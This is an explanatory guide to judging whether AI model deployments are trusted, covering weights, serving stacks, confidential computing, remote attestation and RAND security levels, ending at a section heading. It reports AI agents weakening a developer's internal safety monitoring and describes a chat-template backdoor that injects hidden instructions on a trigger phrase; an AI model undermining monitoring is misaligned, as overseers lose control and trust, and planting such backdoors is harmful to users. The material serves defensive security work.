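# How to judge whether an AI model deployment is trusted: criteria of integrity and access

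## What is being classified, and what "trusted" means

A deployment is a running copy of an AI model that is connected to users, together with the software that serves it, the machines it runs on, the keys that unlock it, and the people and programs with rights over it. One model usually has many deployments. Its developer may run it in a company data centre, run it on rented cloud machines, and license it to customers who run it in their own buildings. These deployments all look the same to a person typing a question, but they can differ greatly in who can read the question and in whether the model that answers is the one the person thinks it is.

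Someone who depends on a deployment judges it and gives it a trust class, a label that applies to a stated use and a stated adversary. The same deployment can therefore have several labels. For example, a hospital might accept it for drafting press releases but refuse it for patient records.

### Weights and serving stack

The weights of a language model are the numbers that training produced, usually billions of them. The serving stack is everything else that shapes the output: the inference engine that does the arithmetic, the tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model reads, the chat template that puts a conversation in the format the model learned, the configuration, any adapters (small sets of weights that modify the main ones), the drivers and the operating system.

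Tampering with the weights is the obvious worry. According to Google's security blog (2025), an attacker who can alter a stored model may change the weights slightly to shift its behaviour, or add a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only on particular inputs. Some file formats also let an attacker hide code that runs when a program opens the model.

A deployment can be compromised even if its weights are intact. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the chat template, a small program that runs on every request. They added fewer than ten lines, which search the user's latest message for a trigger phrase and, if they find it, insert a hidden instruction before the operator's own. Average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on questions with the trigger and did not measurably fall on other questions. The attack worked across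 eighteen models and four inference engines, and the altered files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models.

A check of the weights alone would miss a change to the template. In the file format that Fogel and colleagues studied, the template and weights are stored in one file, so a check of the whole file would reveal the change, but only to someone who has a reliable original to compare it with. Many of these files come from community members who compress and repackage a developer's release, and in those cases it is not obvious which file is the original.

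Proof that an approved program is running can also leave open which weights it has loaded. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposes a generic loader program that decrypts and runs whatever model its owner supplies, so the same approved loader can run many different models.

Faults in the serving stack also arise without an attacker. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes several weeks in which infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to one model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A separate misconfiguration occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

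Which layers of a deployment need checking depends on who relies on it. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding tool to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that capped the length of replies. The programming interface and the inference layer beneath the tool were unaffected. A developer who calls that interface directly can therefore leave the coding tool out of the assessment, but a programmer who works through the tool has to include it.

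### Three parties and their secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties. The model owner trained or adapted the model and wants to keep its weights and architecture from the other two. The data owner, often the user, wants to keep inputs and outputs from the other two. The service provider runs the computers and either rents out bare machines or offers a finished inference service. It wants to assure the other two that it can't see the weights or the data.

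These goals are hard to satisfy together because a processor needs the weights and the input in readable form to compute an answer. Techniques exist for computing on data while it stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for models of this size. Secrecy therefore has to depend on controlling the place where decryption happens.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide for companies that run someone else's model, divides the roles more finely. For instance, the other parties trust the operator of the machines to launch the service correctly and keep it available, but the operator gets no access to unencrypted weights, model keys or the running program's memory. The model provider gets no access to the customer's stored data or operational logs. Such a list is more useful than a general promise of security because someone can test each exclusion separately.

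One organisation may hold several roles, and that changes which secrets matter. A hospital that runs a licensed model on its own servers is both data owner and service provider. Its administrators are much less of a threat to the hospital than to the model owner, whose valuable weights are now on servers run by people it doesn't know.

### Integrity, access and behaviour

A deployment has integrity if it is running the approved model on the approved software. Access covers who can read the weights or the data, and who can start, stop or change the deployment. A deployment can meet one criterion and fail the other. For example, it may run exactly the right files on a host whose administrator can copy every prompt out of memory, or it may run a poisoned chat template on a machine with tightly restricted access.

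The integrity and access criteria are not independent. An integrity check describes the deployment only at the time of the check, and anyone with write access can make the result out of date a minute later, so write access matters for both criteria.

Integrity and access do not establish whether the model behaves well. The Claude Code changes are a mild example. Anthropic had reviewed and shipped them itself, so comparing the running software with the approved version would have found a match. In a more serious case, OpenAI disclosed that two of its own agents had weakened its safety monitoring during internal coding tasks in October 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Confirming that the approved model was running would not have prevented that.

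Availability also falls outside. As NVIDIA points out, an operator who cannot read anything in a protected machine can still switch it off.

### "Trusted" and "trustworthy"

Security engineers call a part of a system "trusted" if its failure would break the security guarantee, so the word is not praise as it is in ordinary speech. A part that deserves this reliance is "trustworthy". For example, a compiler that nobody has examined in years is trusted if a flaw in it could leak the model's weights, but it may or may not be trustworthy.

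The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and people that are trusted in this sense, and designers try to keep it small. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches an inference server built this way. Only a small loader handles decrypted data. Most of the server is untrusted, and engineers can change that part often without putting secrecy at risk.

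That design has trusted components besides the loader. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, and a keyserver controls which environments may receive decryption keys, so both servers are trusted. Anthropic also said it would rely on its compute providers for the physical security of the data centre and for the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines, because the means of sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established. This seems typical of the field, where the component named "trusted" is rarely the only one whose failure could compromise the system.

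*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the internet's main standards body, makes a related distinction. It defines trust as a choice that one party makes about another system, and trustworthiness as a quality of that system that can inform the choice. On this view, a technical check never produces trust by itself, and two careful organisations may make different choices based on the same results.

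### The basic tools

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte string. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify one exact set of weights, however large.

A digital signature links a file to its signer, who computes the signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature is not evidence that the signer was right to approve the file or kept the key safe.

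A measurement is the recorded hash of a piece of code, configuration or data, taken as the computer loads it. The reference value is the approved measurement that someone later compares it with.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it has three properties. Even the core of the operating system cannot read its memory. Debugging is turned off, so an observer cannot use it to watch or alter the program. The TEE can also produce signed proof of what code it is running. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE, using technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

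Remote attestation means sending such proof to a distant party. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, the machine being examined produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values under a policy and issues a result. A relying party then applies its own policy to that result and acts on it. For example, a bank's server completes or refuses a transaction, or a hospital's system sends or withholds a health record. The verifier and relying party may be the same organisation, or even the same computer.

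One use case for attestation is protecting a machine-learning model. The relying party is the service that holds the model, and it releases the model, or a key to decrypt it, only after a successful attestation. A data owner deciding whether to send a prompt is also a relying party. The model owner and the data owner can therefore both want evidence about the same machine, but have different concerns.

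### From trusted pools to four kinds of evidence

Cloud operators were sorting machines by attestation well before the security of model weights became a concern. *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2015), a report from the US standards institute NIST, described trusted compute pools, which are groups of servers in a data centre that have each passed an attested start-up and to which an operator can confine sensitive work. OpenStack, a widely used open-source cloud system, offered a version, described in its manual *Trusted compute pools*. Servers with Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) measured their firmware, hypervisor and operating system at boot, and an attestation server compared the results with a database of known-good values. Customers requested a trusted host by choosing a machine type that the administrator had marked as trusted.

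OpenStack's *Remove deprecated TrustedFilter* (2017) records the feature's removal and describes it as always experimental, with no continuous testing and no reported users. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) still uses Intel's TXT, combining it with TDX confidential VMs so that a remote party can verify which platform a VM is really running on.

For an AI deployment, the old pools had two limits. Their measurements stopped at the operating system, so they covered neither the weights nor the chat template. The pools also confirmed that the hypervisor was the approved one, but it could still read its guests' memory, which a confidential VM is meant to prevent. Bartock and colleagues expected attestation only to expose unauthorised changes sooner, not to stop attacks from succeeding. They called the upkeep of known-good values a critical operational challenge, and it remains one.

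Attestation is now one of four kinds of evidence that can support a trust class. The measurements are evidence about integrity, and the signed proof is evidence about access when it shows that the hardware is keeping the host out.

Encrypting an image and making it read-only are separate protections, and neither can replace the other. Encryption prevents a thief without the key from reading a stolen disk. A read-only image keeps the software from departing from its approved state while it runs.

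Some deployments cannot start until a person or service supplies a credential, so whoever holds the credential decides whether they start. A passphrase typed at a console shows that someone who knew it was there, but nothing about the machine that received it. For this reason, owners increasingly want the machine to be attested before it receives the key.

Peer comparison compares a deployment's measurements or outputs with those of copies that should be identical, so it cannot detect a fault that every copy shares. Anthropic holds Claude to strict equivalence standards across three makes of chip. The bug that produced stray Thai characters affected Anthropic's own service but not the partner clouds. A comparison might have exposed that difference, although Anthropic's own evaluations at the time missed the degradation.

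### One model, four deployments

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (also called weights), each stored as a 16-bit number. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 GB. Four deployments offer this model.

Deployment A runs in the model owner's own data centre, without TEEs. Deployment B runs in a rented cloud on confidential VMs, with graphics processors (GPUs) that have similar protection. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* places this GPU protection in its third hardware generation. Deployment C uses the same technology as B on a customer's premises. Deployment D uses open weights, which anyone may download. A third-party company hosts them and gives customers access only through an API, which accepts requests and returns answers.

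| | Who runs the machines | From whom the weights need protection | From whom the prompts need protection | What a distant party can examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model owner | Outsiders and unauthorised staff | The model owner's staff | The owner's records and any boot measurements it shares |
| B | A cloud company | The cloud company and the data owner | The cloud company and the model owner | Signed attestation from processor and GPU |
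| C | The customer, who is also the data owner | The customer | The model owner | Signed attestation from a machine the customer can physically open |
| D | A hosting company | Nobody, since they are public | The hosting company | The answers that come back |

The descriptions of B and C are almost the same, and both might run the same software, but in C the party with a motive to extract the weights has the machine in its own building. NVIDIA lists physical attack among the threats its confidential computing does not protect against. The list also includes a malicious image from the model provider and an application that logs the prompts it handles, both of which are threats in B as much as in C.

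NVIDIA also compares three ways to deliver a model: an API service protects the model owner, open weights on the customer's own machines protect the data owner, and confidential computing protects both. NVIDIA sells hardware for confidential computing, and it lists exceptions to that last claim. D fits none of the three. Its customers could download the original weights and hash them to get a reference value, but they have no measurement of the deployed model to compare with it. The host could be using a compressed copy, an altered template or a different model, and it can read every prompt.

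## Choosing the adversary and the level of protection

We can judge whether a deployment is trusted only after naming the asset to protect, the adversary who might attack it and the use that depends on it. Evidence can support or refute the claim that deployment B keeps patients' prompts from the cloud company's administrators, but not the claim that deployment B is "secure". The claim about administrators could be true even if an employee of the model owner approved a new serving program that copies every prompt to a log.

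Each asset needs different evidence. An adversary may want to steal the weights, alter the weights or the surrounding software, or read the prompts and answers. A developer may also want to protect its know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the techniques behind better AI systems could leak in a brief conversation, which an attested machine would not prevent. RAND, the US research organisation that published the paper, frames security as a conditional question that also suits deployments: if an organisation wants to protect a given insight against an adversary of a given capability, what would it probably need?

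The harm a failure would do depends on what the deployment is used for, so a hospital can accept a deployment for press releases and refuse the same one for patient records.

### Five adversaries, four deployments

An outside attacker starts with no rights and has to break in, for instance with a stolen password or a software flaw. A cloud administrator already controls the host and its hypervisor. A customer with physical access has the machine in its own building and can take its time. An employee of the model owner may be able to read the weights or approve the software that handles them. A state intelligence service can work from any of these positions, because it can hack from outside, bribe an employee, pressure a cloud company or tamper with hardware before delivery.

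The table lists what each adversary could target in A (the owner's data centre), B (a rented cloud), C (a customer's premises) and D (open weights on a third party's machines). "Integrity" here means altering the model or its serving stack.

| Adversary | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Weights, prompts, integrity | Weights, prompts, integrity | Weights, prompts, integrity | Prompts, integrity |
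| Cloud or hosting administrator | Absent | Weights, prompts, integrity | Absent | Prompts, integrity |
| Customer with physical access | Absent | Absent | Weights, integrity | Absent |
| Employee of the model owner | Weights, prompts, integrity | Prompts and integrity, through approved software | Prompts and integrity, through approved software | Integrity, before the weights' release |
| State service | Weights, prompts, integrity | Weights, prompts, integrity | Weights, prompts, integrity | Prompts, integrity |

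Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, count AI agents among a data centre's insiders because agents act autonomously. An agent with permission to change the serving configuration therefore belongs on the list of possible adversaries, along with the employees who have that permission.

A deployment's location affects which states to consider as adversaries. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. That was mainly an attack on availability, but a state that can reach a building may also be able to enter it. Moving B to another country can therefore change its trust class even if the machines and software stay the same.

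### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for attacker strength comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They generally assign a defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks. From level 3 up, they also recommend several independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

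| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

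For SL5 the wording is weaker: someone could "plausibly" claim that the system stops most such operations.

The scale ranks attackers more by their resources than by the access they already have. The customer in C may have a modest budget but already has the machine, so C can need physical protection that RAND introduces at SL4, even when no state is interested in it. RAND's estimates of attackers' capabilities also date from 2024. Guo and Tomlinson warn that AI makes attacks cheaper and speeds up the exploitation of unknown flaws, so a criminal group may now have tools that RAND's experts thought only states had.

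At SL4, RAND recommends running the model in a TEE that resists physical attack, which the GPU TEEs of the time did not. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there. Read literally, this rules out the common arrangement in which a separate service holds the key and sends it to approved machines. The TEE may run only signed code that was specified and audited in advance, and that code may output only the model's response. The audit is necessary because attestation can show which program is running, but not whether that program could leak the weights.

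For models in production at SL5, RAND proposes a device that would keep the weights inside it, much as a hardware security module lets banks and certificate authorities use a secret key without releasing it. The device would allow only inference and limited fine-tuning. Its hardware would enforce those limits, so a valid signature on bad code would not be enough to get the weights out. RAND also asks for formal verification of critical hardware, meaning a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. The keys would have no recovery procedure, so losing a key would mean losing the data. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device and judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

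These levels are recommendations, which RAND describes as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and RAND set up no process for certifying a deployment as SL4. An owner who claims a level can still support the claim with test results, which are much better evidence than a list of installed security products. At SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team to attack the system, with access to its design, its code and employee credentials. The team tests each independent layer separately, and one broken layer counts as a failure of the whole system. At SL4, the owner also plants software inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside address.

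RAND studied the theft of weights and left integrity out of its scope, but one of its SL3 measures is relevant to integrity. The operator keeps a read-only, hashed "gold image" of the software that protects the weights and frequently compares the running copies with it. RAND notes that operators could extend this method to check the integrity of the whole system. Unless they do, a high security level is only weak evidence that users are getting the approved model.

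### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top security level into draft controls. It is version 0.1, written within the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project. Its adversary is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years, have up to $1 billion and know techniques years ahead of published research. The standard covers the integrity and availability of models as well as secrecy, and its protected assets include research, inputs and outputs.

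The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large US government catalogue of security controls. Many of the controls contain blanks. For example, control IA-3 requires organisations to authenticate "organization-defined devices" before they connect. The overlay fills in the blank with AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) inside "Weight Enclaves", the isolated parts of the network where the most sensitive models run. Organisations that already use the catalogue only have to deal with what the overlay changes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends the same approach, after a survey found that the common standards were not designed for AI training.

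The controls below are the most directly relevant to whether an accelerator is running approved code. Thiergart and colleagues say buyers should test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, to confirm that memory isolation and attestation work and that the accelerators reject unsigned firmware. The other tests in the last column are inferred from the wording of the controls.

| Control | What the accelerator must do | Evidence that it does |
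|---|---|---|
| IA-3 | Prove its identity and configuration without relying on the host | A signed attestation that a distant party can verify |
| SC-28(3) | Keep its keys where the host cannot read them | Failed attempts to read them from the host |
| SC-49 | Block the host from sensitive memory | Failed reads by a host with full privileges |
| SC-8(1) | Encrypt data that travels between chips | Traffic captured on the link is unreadable |
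| SI-7(9), SI-7(10) | Start only with firmware signed by the manufacturer | Boot measurements, and refusal of unsigned firmware |
| SI-7(15) | Run only signed code, down to individual operations | Refusal of unsigned code, and a tamper-evident log of continuing attestation |
| SR-9 | Resist or detect tampering wherever data is unencrypted | Physical tests of the chip and its memory |

Sample tests show that a design works in the units tested, but they provide little evidence about whether a chip was substituted elsewhere in the delivery, so the standard also includes physical inspection and supplier checks. The controls in the table authenticate chips, firmware and code, so the owner still needs separate evidence of which weights the code has loaded.

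Signing every operation is also not enough, because a compromised host might send the weights out by calling approved operations in an unusual order. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and found no defence against it in current commercial accelerators. They suggest having firmware check the order of operations, as the 2024 research design Ascend-CC does. The alternative is to combine operations into larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. This avoids waiting for the chip vendor but may make the software harder to build.

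The proposed standard identifies two further gaps in current chips. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the main processor, whereas the standard calls for the accelerator to control both itself. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks. Today's hardware therefore leaves SC-49 and SR-9 at least partly unmet. The standard is still a proposal, with substantial revisions expected. It leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and this version has no measures specific to a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out.

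### A data centre built only for inference

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach for a broad range of AI work, including research and public services. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a much narrower design, for facilities that only run trained models, and concludes that organisations can build them now with proven technology. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts. Data diodes limit the flow of information by letting data pass in one direction only, and formally verified protocols govern exchanges between the parts. The aim is to protect the secrecy and integrity of the weights, algorithms and data users send.

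In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) secure an AI data centre against a state by giving up functions. They first laid out the process steps and a generic architecture, then cut the steps and features that the data centre could do without. The resulting design has intermittent service that tolerates delay, fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, restricted physical deliveries and very few people on site. They see limited potential in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

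RAND recommends its proposed facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that their operating limits make them unsuitable for most other work. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so "can be built today" is a judgement about the available parts, not a report on a working facility. To show that a finished building met the design, its owner would need the proofs for the protocols, evidence that the installed hardware matches the verified design, and results from attacks on the completed system. The proofs are not enough on their own because they are of little use if a contractor has connected an extra cable.

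### The NIST draft

Guo and Tomlinson's analysis, published in July 2026 as the initial public draft of NIST SP 800-239, covers the computing environment of AI data centres and leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to other work. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" among users, model owners and operators, in which the operator also worries that a customer's workload may attack the data centre. This suggests that a different customer on the same hardware could be another adversary for B and D. If an accelerator does not clear its memory properly after a task, the next customer may be able to read what is left.

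The draft also covers threats below the operating system. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It can change start-up settings and install firmware, so an attacker who controls it may get around the operating system's protections. Guo and Tomlinson recommend hardware that verifies software before it runs, confidential computing, and final human approval before a model goes into production.

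These recommendations are voluntary and don define a passing result. Reasonable evidence would include boot measurements that cover the firmware, a valid attestation, and an approval record that names the exact model version. The document's status may change, since earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, became conditions of government contracts, as the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. Guo and Tomlinson find that AI data centres currently lack established security standards of their own. A customer who wants a binding requirement has to write it into a contract.

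### What the high levels cost

RAND suggests that at SL4, hardware should limit the total data leaving the protected area in a year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%. For the 140 GB model in the running example, that is 7 GB a year, or about 220 bytes a second, which is fewer than 40 words of English a second for all users combined. A 2 TB model could send out about 14 times as much, which is still very little for a public service. Adding more protected sites would raise the total, but it would also let a thief who collected from all of them take more data.

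The limits also need to be adjusted to the model's size. One SL5 option caps the data leaving an isolated network at 50 GB a month. At that rate, a 2 TB model would take more than three years to copy out, but a 140 GB model could leave in under three months if the reviewers who must approve each transfer failed to notice. Thiergart and colleagues write that a bandwidth limit works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it.

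The organisation has to change as well. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people with a veto over product decisions. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves, so researchers must have every program tested and signed before running it there. Even attestation alone takes effort. In a survey reported by VentureBeat, 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestation and 75% were held back by a lack of skills.

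The protection this money would buy is also uncertain. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The case for high levels of protection rests on the value of the asset and on lead times. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company whose models are close to automating AI research, where stolen weights could give a rival state much of the benefit. A company cannot take back stolen weights or add missing security features to chips it has already bought. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attacks. The Institute for Security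 and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* likewise concludes that current best practice falls short of SL5. It proposes preparing the slow parts now, so that a company could activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

That seems sensible for the few models whose theft would endanger the public, but it is a poor reason to demand SL5 everywhere. The weights in D are already public, so there is no point in spending money to keep them secret. A hospital that wants to hide prompts from a cloud administrator needs good attestation and audited software, and would gain little from armed guards or an eight-layer defence of another organisation's weights.

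### From an adversary to a list of evidence

The following procedure works for one adversary at a time. The example is the customer in C.

1. Write down the asset, the adversary and the use in one sentence. "The customer's engineers must not be able to copy the weights while the company uses the model to summarise contracts."
2. List everything the adversary can already reach. In C this includes the disks, the network, the host's administrator account and the inside of the machine.
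3. For each item, state what has to be true for the asset to stay safe. The disks hold only encrypted weights, the host cannot read protected memory, the approved program cannot output the weights, and opening the case reveals nothing useful.
4. Name the evidence for each statement, and someone other than the adversary who can vouch for it. The chip's signed attestation can support the claim about the host, an outside auditor can report on the program, and a laboratory can test the hardware. Assurances from the customer's own administrators do not count.
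5. Give each piece of evidence an expiry date or an event that cancels it, such as a software update.
6. Mark the statements that have no evidence and decide what to do about them. Since commercial threat models exclude physical attack, the claim about opening the case will probably stay unsupported in C. The owner can send a less valuable model, keep the machine in a building that the customer does not control, or accept the risk in writing.

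If the adversary is an employee of the model owner, the same steps lead to records showing that two people approved each change, kept in a log that neither can edit. If the adversary is a state service, the owner has to combine the lists for every position the service could occupy and add evidence about where the hardware came from. In D, a customer who fears the hosting company will find almost every line empty and should keep confidential prompts out of D.

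## Checking the machine and its software by remote attestation

Deployment B runs in a rented cloud and must satisfy two relying parties. One is the model owner's key broker, the service that releases the decryption key, and the other is a hospital that wants to send prompts.

Suppose B is a confidential VM on a server with Intel TDX and eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. One attestation then goes as follows.

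1. While the VM starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it.
2. The verifier sends a random number.
3. The processor's protected signing software signs the measurements together with that number.
4. Each GPU signs a report about itself.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and the certificates behind them.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, applies its policy and issues a result.

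### Measured boot

In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device whose permanent start-up code measures the bootloader. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can measure an application. The method works only if a program cannot change the record of its own measurement. Otherwise a malicious bootloader could start up and then replace its hash with an approved one.

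TDX keeps these records in special registers. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, a register called MRTD holds the measurement of the VM's firmware, which is the code that runs first. A group of registers called the RTMRs holds measurements of the rest of the boot chain, and customers can add their own measurements to the last one, RTMR3.

Software cannot write a value of its choice into an RTMR. It can only extend the register, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement:

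new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function (SHA-384 in TDX) and ‖ means joining two strings end to end.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this simplified example uses values from 0 to 99. The register starts at 0. Each update multiplies the register's value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits.

| Component loaded | Approved measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement with an altered kernel | Register afterwards |
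|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kernel | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| Serving program | 30 | 33 | 30 | 40 |

The serving program is the same in both cases, but the final value is 40 instead of 33 because each step starts from the previous step's result. Loading the serving program before the kernel would also change the final value, to 43.

In the toy version, an attacker with the altered kernel could get back to 33 by loading a final program that measures 23. SHA-384 makes such a program impractical to find. The final value does not reveal which component changed, so the machine also keeps a log of the measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log, checks that the result matches the signed value, and then examines each entry.

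What the registers cover depends on how the owner built the VM. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a design for clusters of confidential machines in which the launch measurement covers the firmware, kernel, initial file system and application software. By contrast, Intel (2026) published a sample result in which RTMR3 contains only zeros, so nothing has been recorded in it. If B produced the same result, RTMR3 would hold no evidence about B's weights, although the owner could have recorded a digest of them there.

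How much a measurement can be trusted also depends on who signs it. On Google Cloud's machines with AMD SEV-SNP, the processor signs a report on the hardware and firmware, but the evidence about the bootloader and kernel comes from a software component that Google manages. A customer who treats Google's administrators as potential adversaries should give the bootloader and kernel evidence less weight.

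### The nonce and the processor's quote

An attacker could record genuine evidence from a machine, alter the machine and then send the old evidence again. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The machine has to include the nonce in what it signs, so it must have signed the evidence after the nonce was created.

The measurements can still be much older than the signature. If B started three weeks ago, a quote signed today contains boot measurements from that time. A signed timestamp could replace the nonce and avoid the exchange of messages, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no clock of their own and cannot rely on the host's.

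*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how TDX produces its signed evidence, called a quote. The VM gets a report from Intel's TDX module and passes it to the quoting enclave, a separate protected program on the same server. The quoting enclave signs the report with an attestation key. This key has a certificate, a signed statement about who or what holds it. The certificate is signed with another key, which Intel has certified, so the verifier can trace the certificates back to Intel.

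The verifier also checks the chain for revoked certificates, because someone who steals an attestation key can sign false quotes that look valid.

A genuine processor can still be unsafe. Intel's sample result shows a TDX machine with debugging turned off, but lists the platform's security status as "OutOfDate" and includes six security advisories. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design for serving language models on commercially available TEEs, includes a client that accepts this status. That may be reasonable for a research prototype, but B's owner has more to lose and might withhold the key until the cloud company updates the server.

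### The GPU's report and NVIDIA's reference values

The GPU attests itself in a similar way. Schambach and colleagues explain that the GPU generates an attestation key when it starts and signs the public half with an identity key built into the device. It then receives a nonce and returns a signed report containing the nonce and the GPU's measurements. The verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of them have been revoked.

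Next, the verifier reads the versions of the GPU's driver and VBIOS (its start-up firmware). For each, it downloads a reference integrity manifest, a signed file listing the approved measurements for that version. NVIDIA generates these files when it builds the driver and the VBIOS. The GPU passes if every measurement in its report matches an approved one.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that a relying party can read, including whether the nonce matched, whether the signature was valid, the status of each certificate chain and whether debugging is off. Reading them separately is useful because different failures call for different responses. A revoked certificate is a reason to stop using the GPU, but a mismatched measurement may be a software fault. Google Cloud lists a known issue in which GPU attestation can fail on one measurement until someone fully stops and restarts the VM.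 Operators who get used to this may start to ignore failures, so a safer policy is to withhold the key until attestation passes after a restart.

NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its identity, publishes the reference values and runs a remote verification service. Using a different verifier removes only some of the dependence on NVIDIA. For example, Intel's local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs still gets the manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA is therefore part of B's trusted computing base whichever verifier the owner chooses.

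The manifests cover the driver and VBIOS, so B's owner has to supply the reference values for the rest of the VM, which it can calculate from the image it built. The hospital is in a weaker position, because a match proves only that B is running a particular image, and the hospital may not know what that image does. *OpenPcc* addresses this by publishing the source code and build instructions, so that outsiders can rebuild the image and get the same hash. According to its survey of existing systems, Apple publishes the images for its private AI cloud but only part of the source code, and Google and Anthropic publish neither images nor source code for their designs.

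### Binding the evidence together

If the host collects B's processor quote and GPU reports and the verifier checks them separately, a dishonest operator could attach an unprotected GPU to the VM and send a report from a properly configured GPU in the next rack. The quote and the report would both be genuine, but the weights would be on a GPU whose memory the host can read. For this reason, Birkholz and colleagues require a secure association between evidence and the environment it describes.

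*PRA-TLS* (2026) calls the use of another machine's evidence a relay attack. Its defence applies to two TEEs that should be on the same machine, where they can derive the same secret key. One TEE encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other tries to decrypt it. If an attacker has forwarded the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

For a GPU, the confidential VM provides the link. The driver inside the VM sets up an encrypted session with the GPU, and software in the VM requests the GPU's report from the driver. The processor's quote covers the VM's software, so if that software is approved, the verifier can infer that the report came from the GPU B is using. This inference fails if someone can load a false driver, so Google Cloud recommends Secure Boot, which in its service allows only GPU drivers signed by the operating system's distributor.

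Intel calls a GPU on its own an incomplete TEE and recommends composite attestation, which covers both the CPU and the GPU. A client collects evidence from both and sends it to Intel's service. Intel checks the TDX quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and includes NVIDIA's signed answer in its own signed result. This combined result does not prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine. Intel's documentation allows for a GPU on a remote server, so the relying party still depends on the measured software in the VM to have collected the right GPU report.

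The hospital's connection also has to be bound to the evidence. A valid result for B is no help if an impostor has substituted its own encryption key on the way to the hospital. In *OpenPcc*, the VM generates a pair of keys when it starts and keeps the private one in protected memory. It supplies the public one when it requests attestation, and the signed result then contains

SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key).

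The client checks the signature on the result, compares the measurements and settings with its policy, and recalculates this hash from the nonce and the public key it received. An impostor's key would give a different hash. If all three checks pass, the client encrypts the prompt so that only the VM with the matching private key can read it.

### Several GPUs and the links between them

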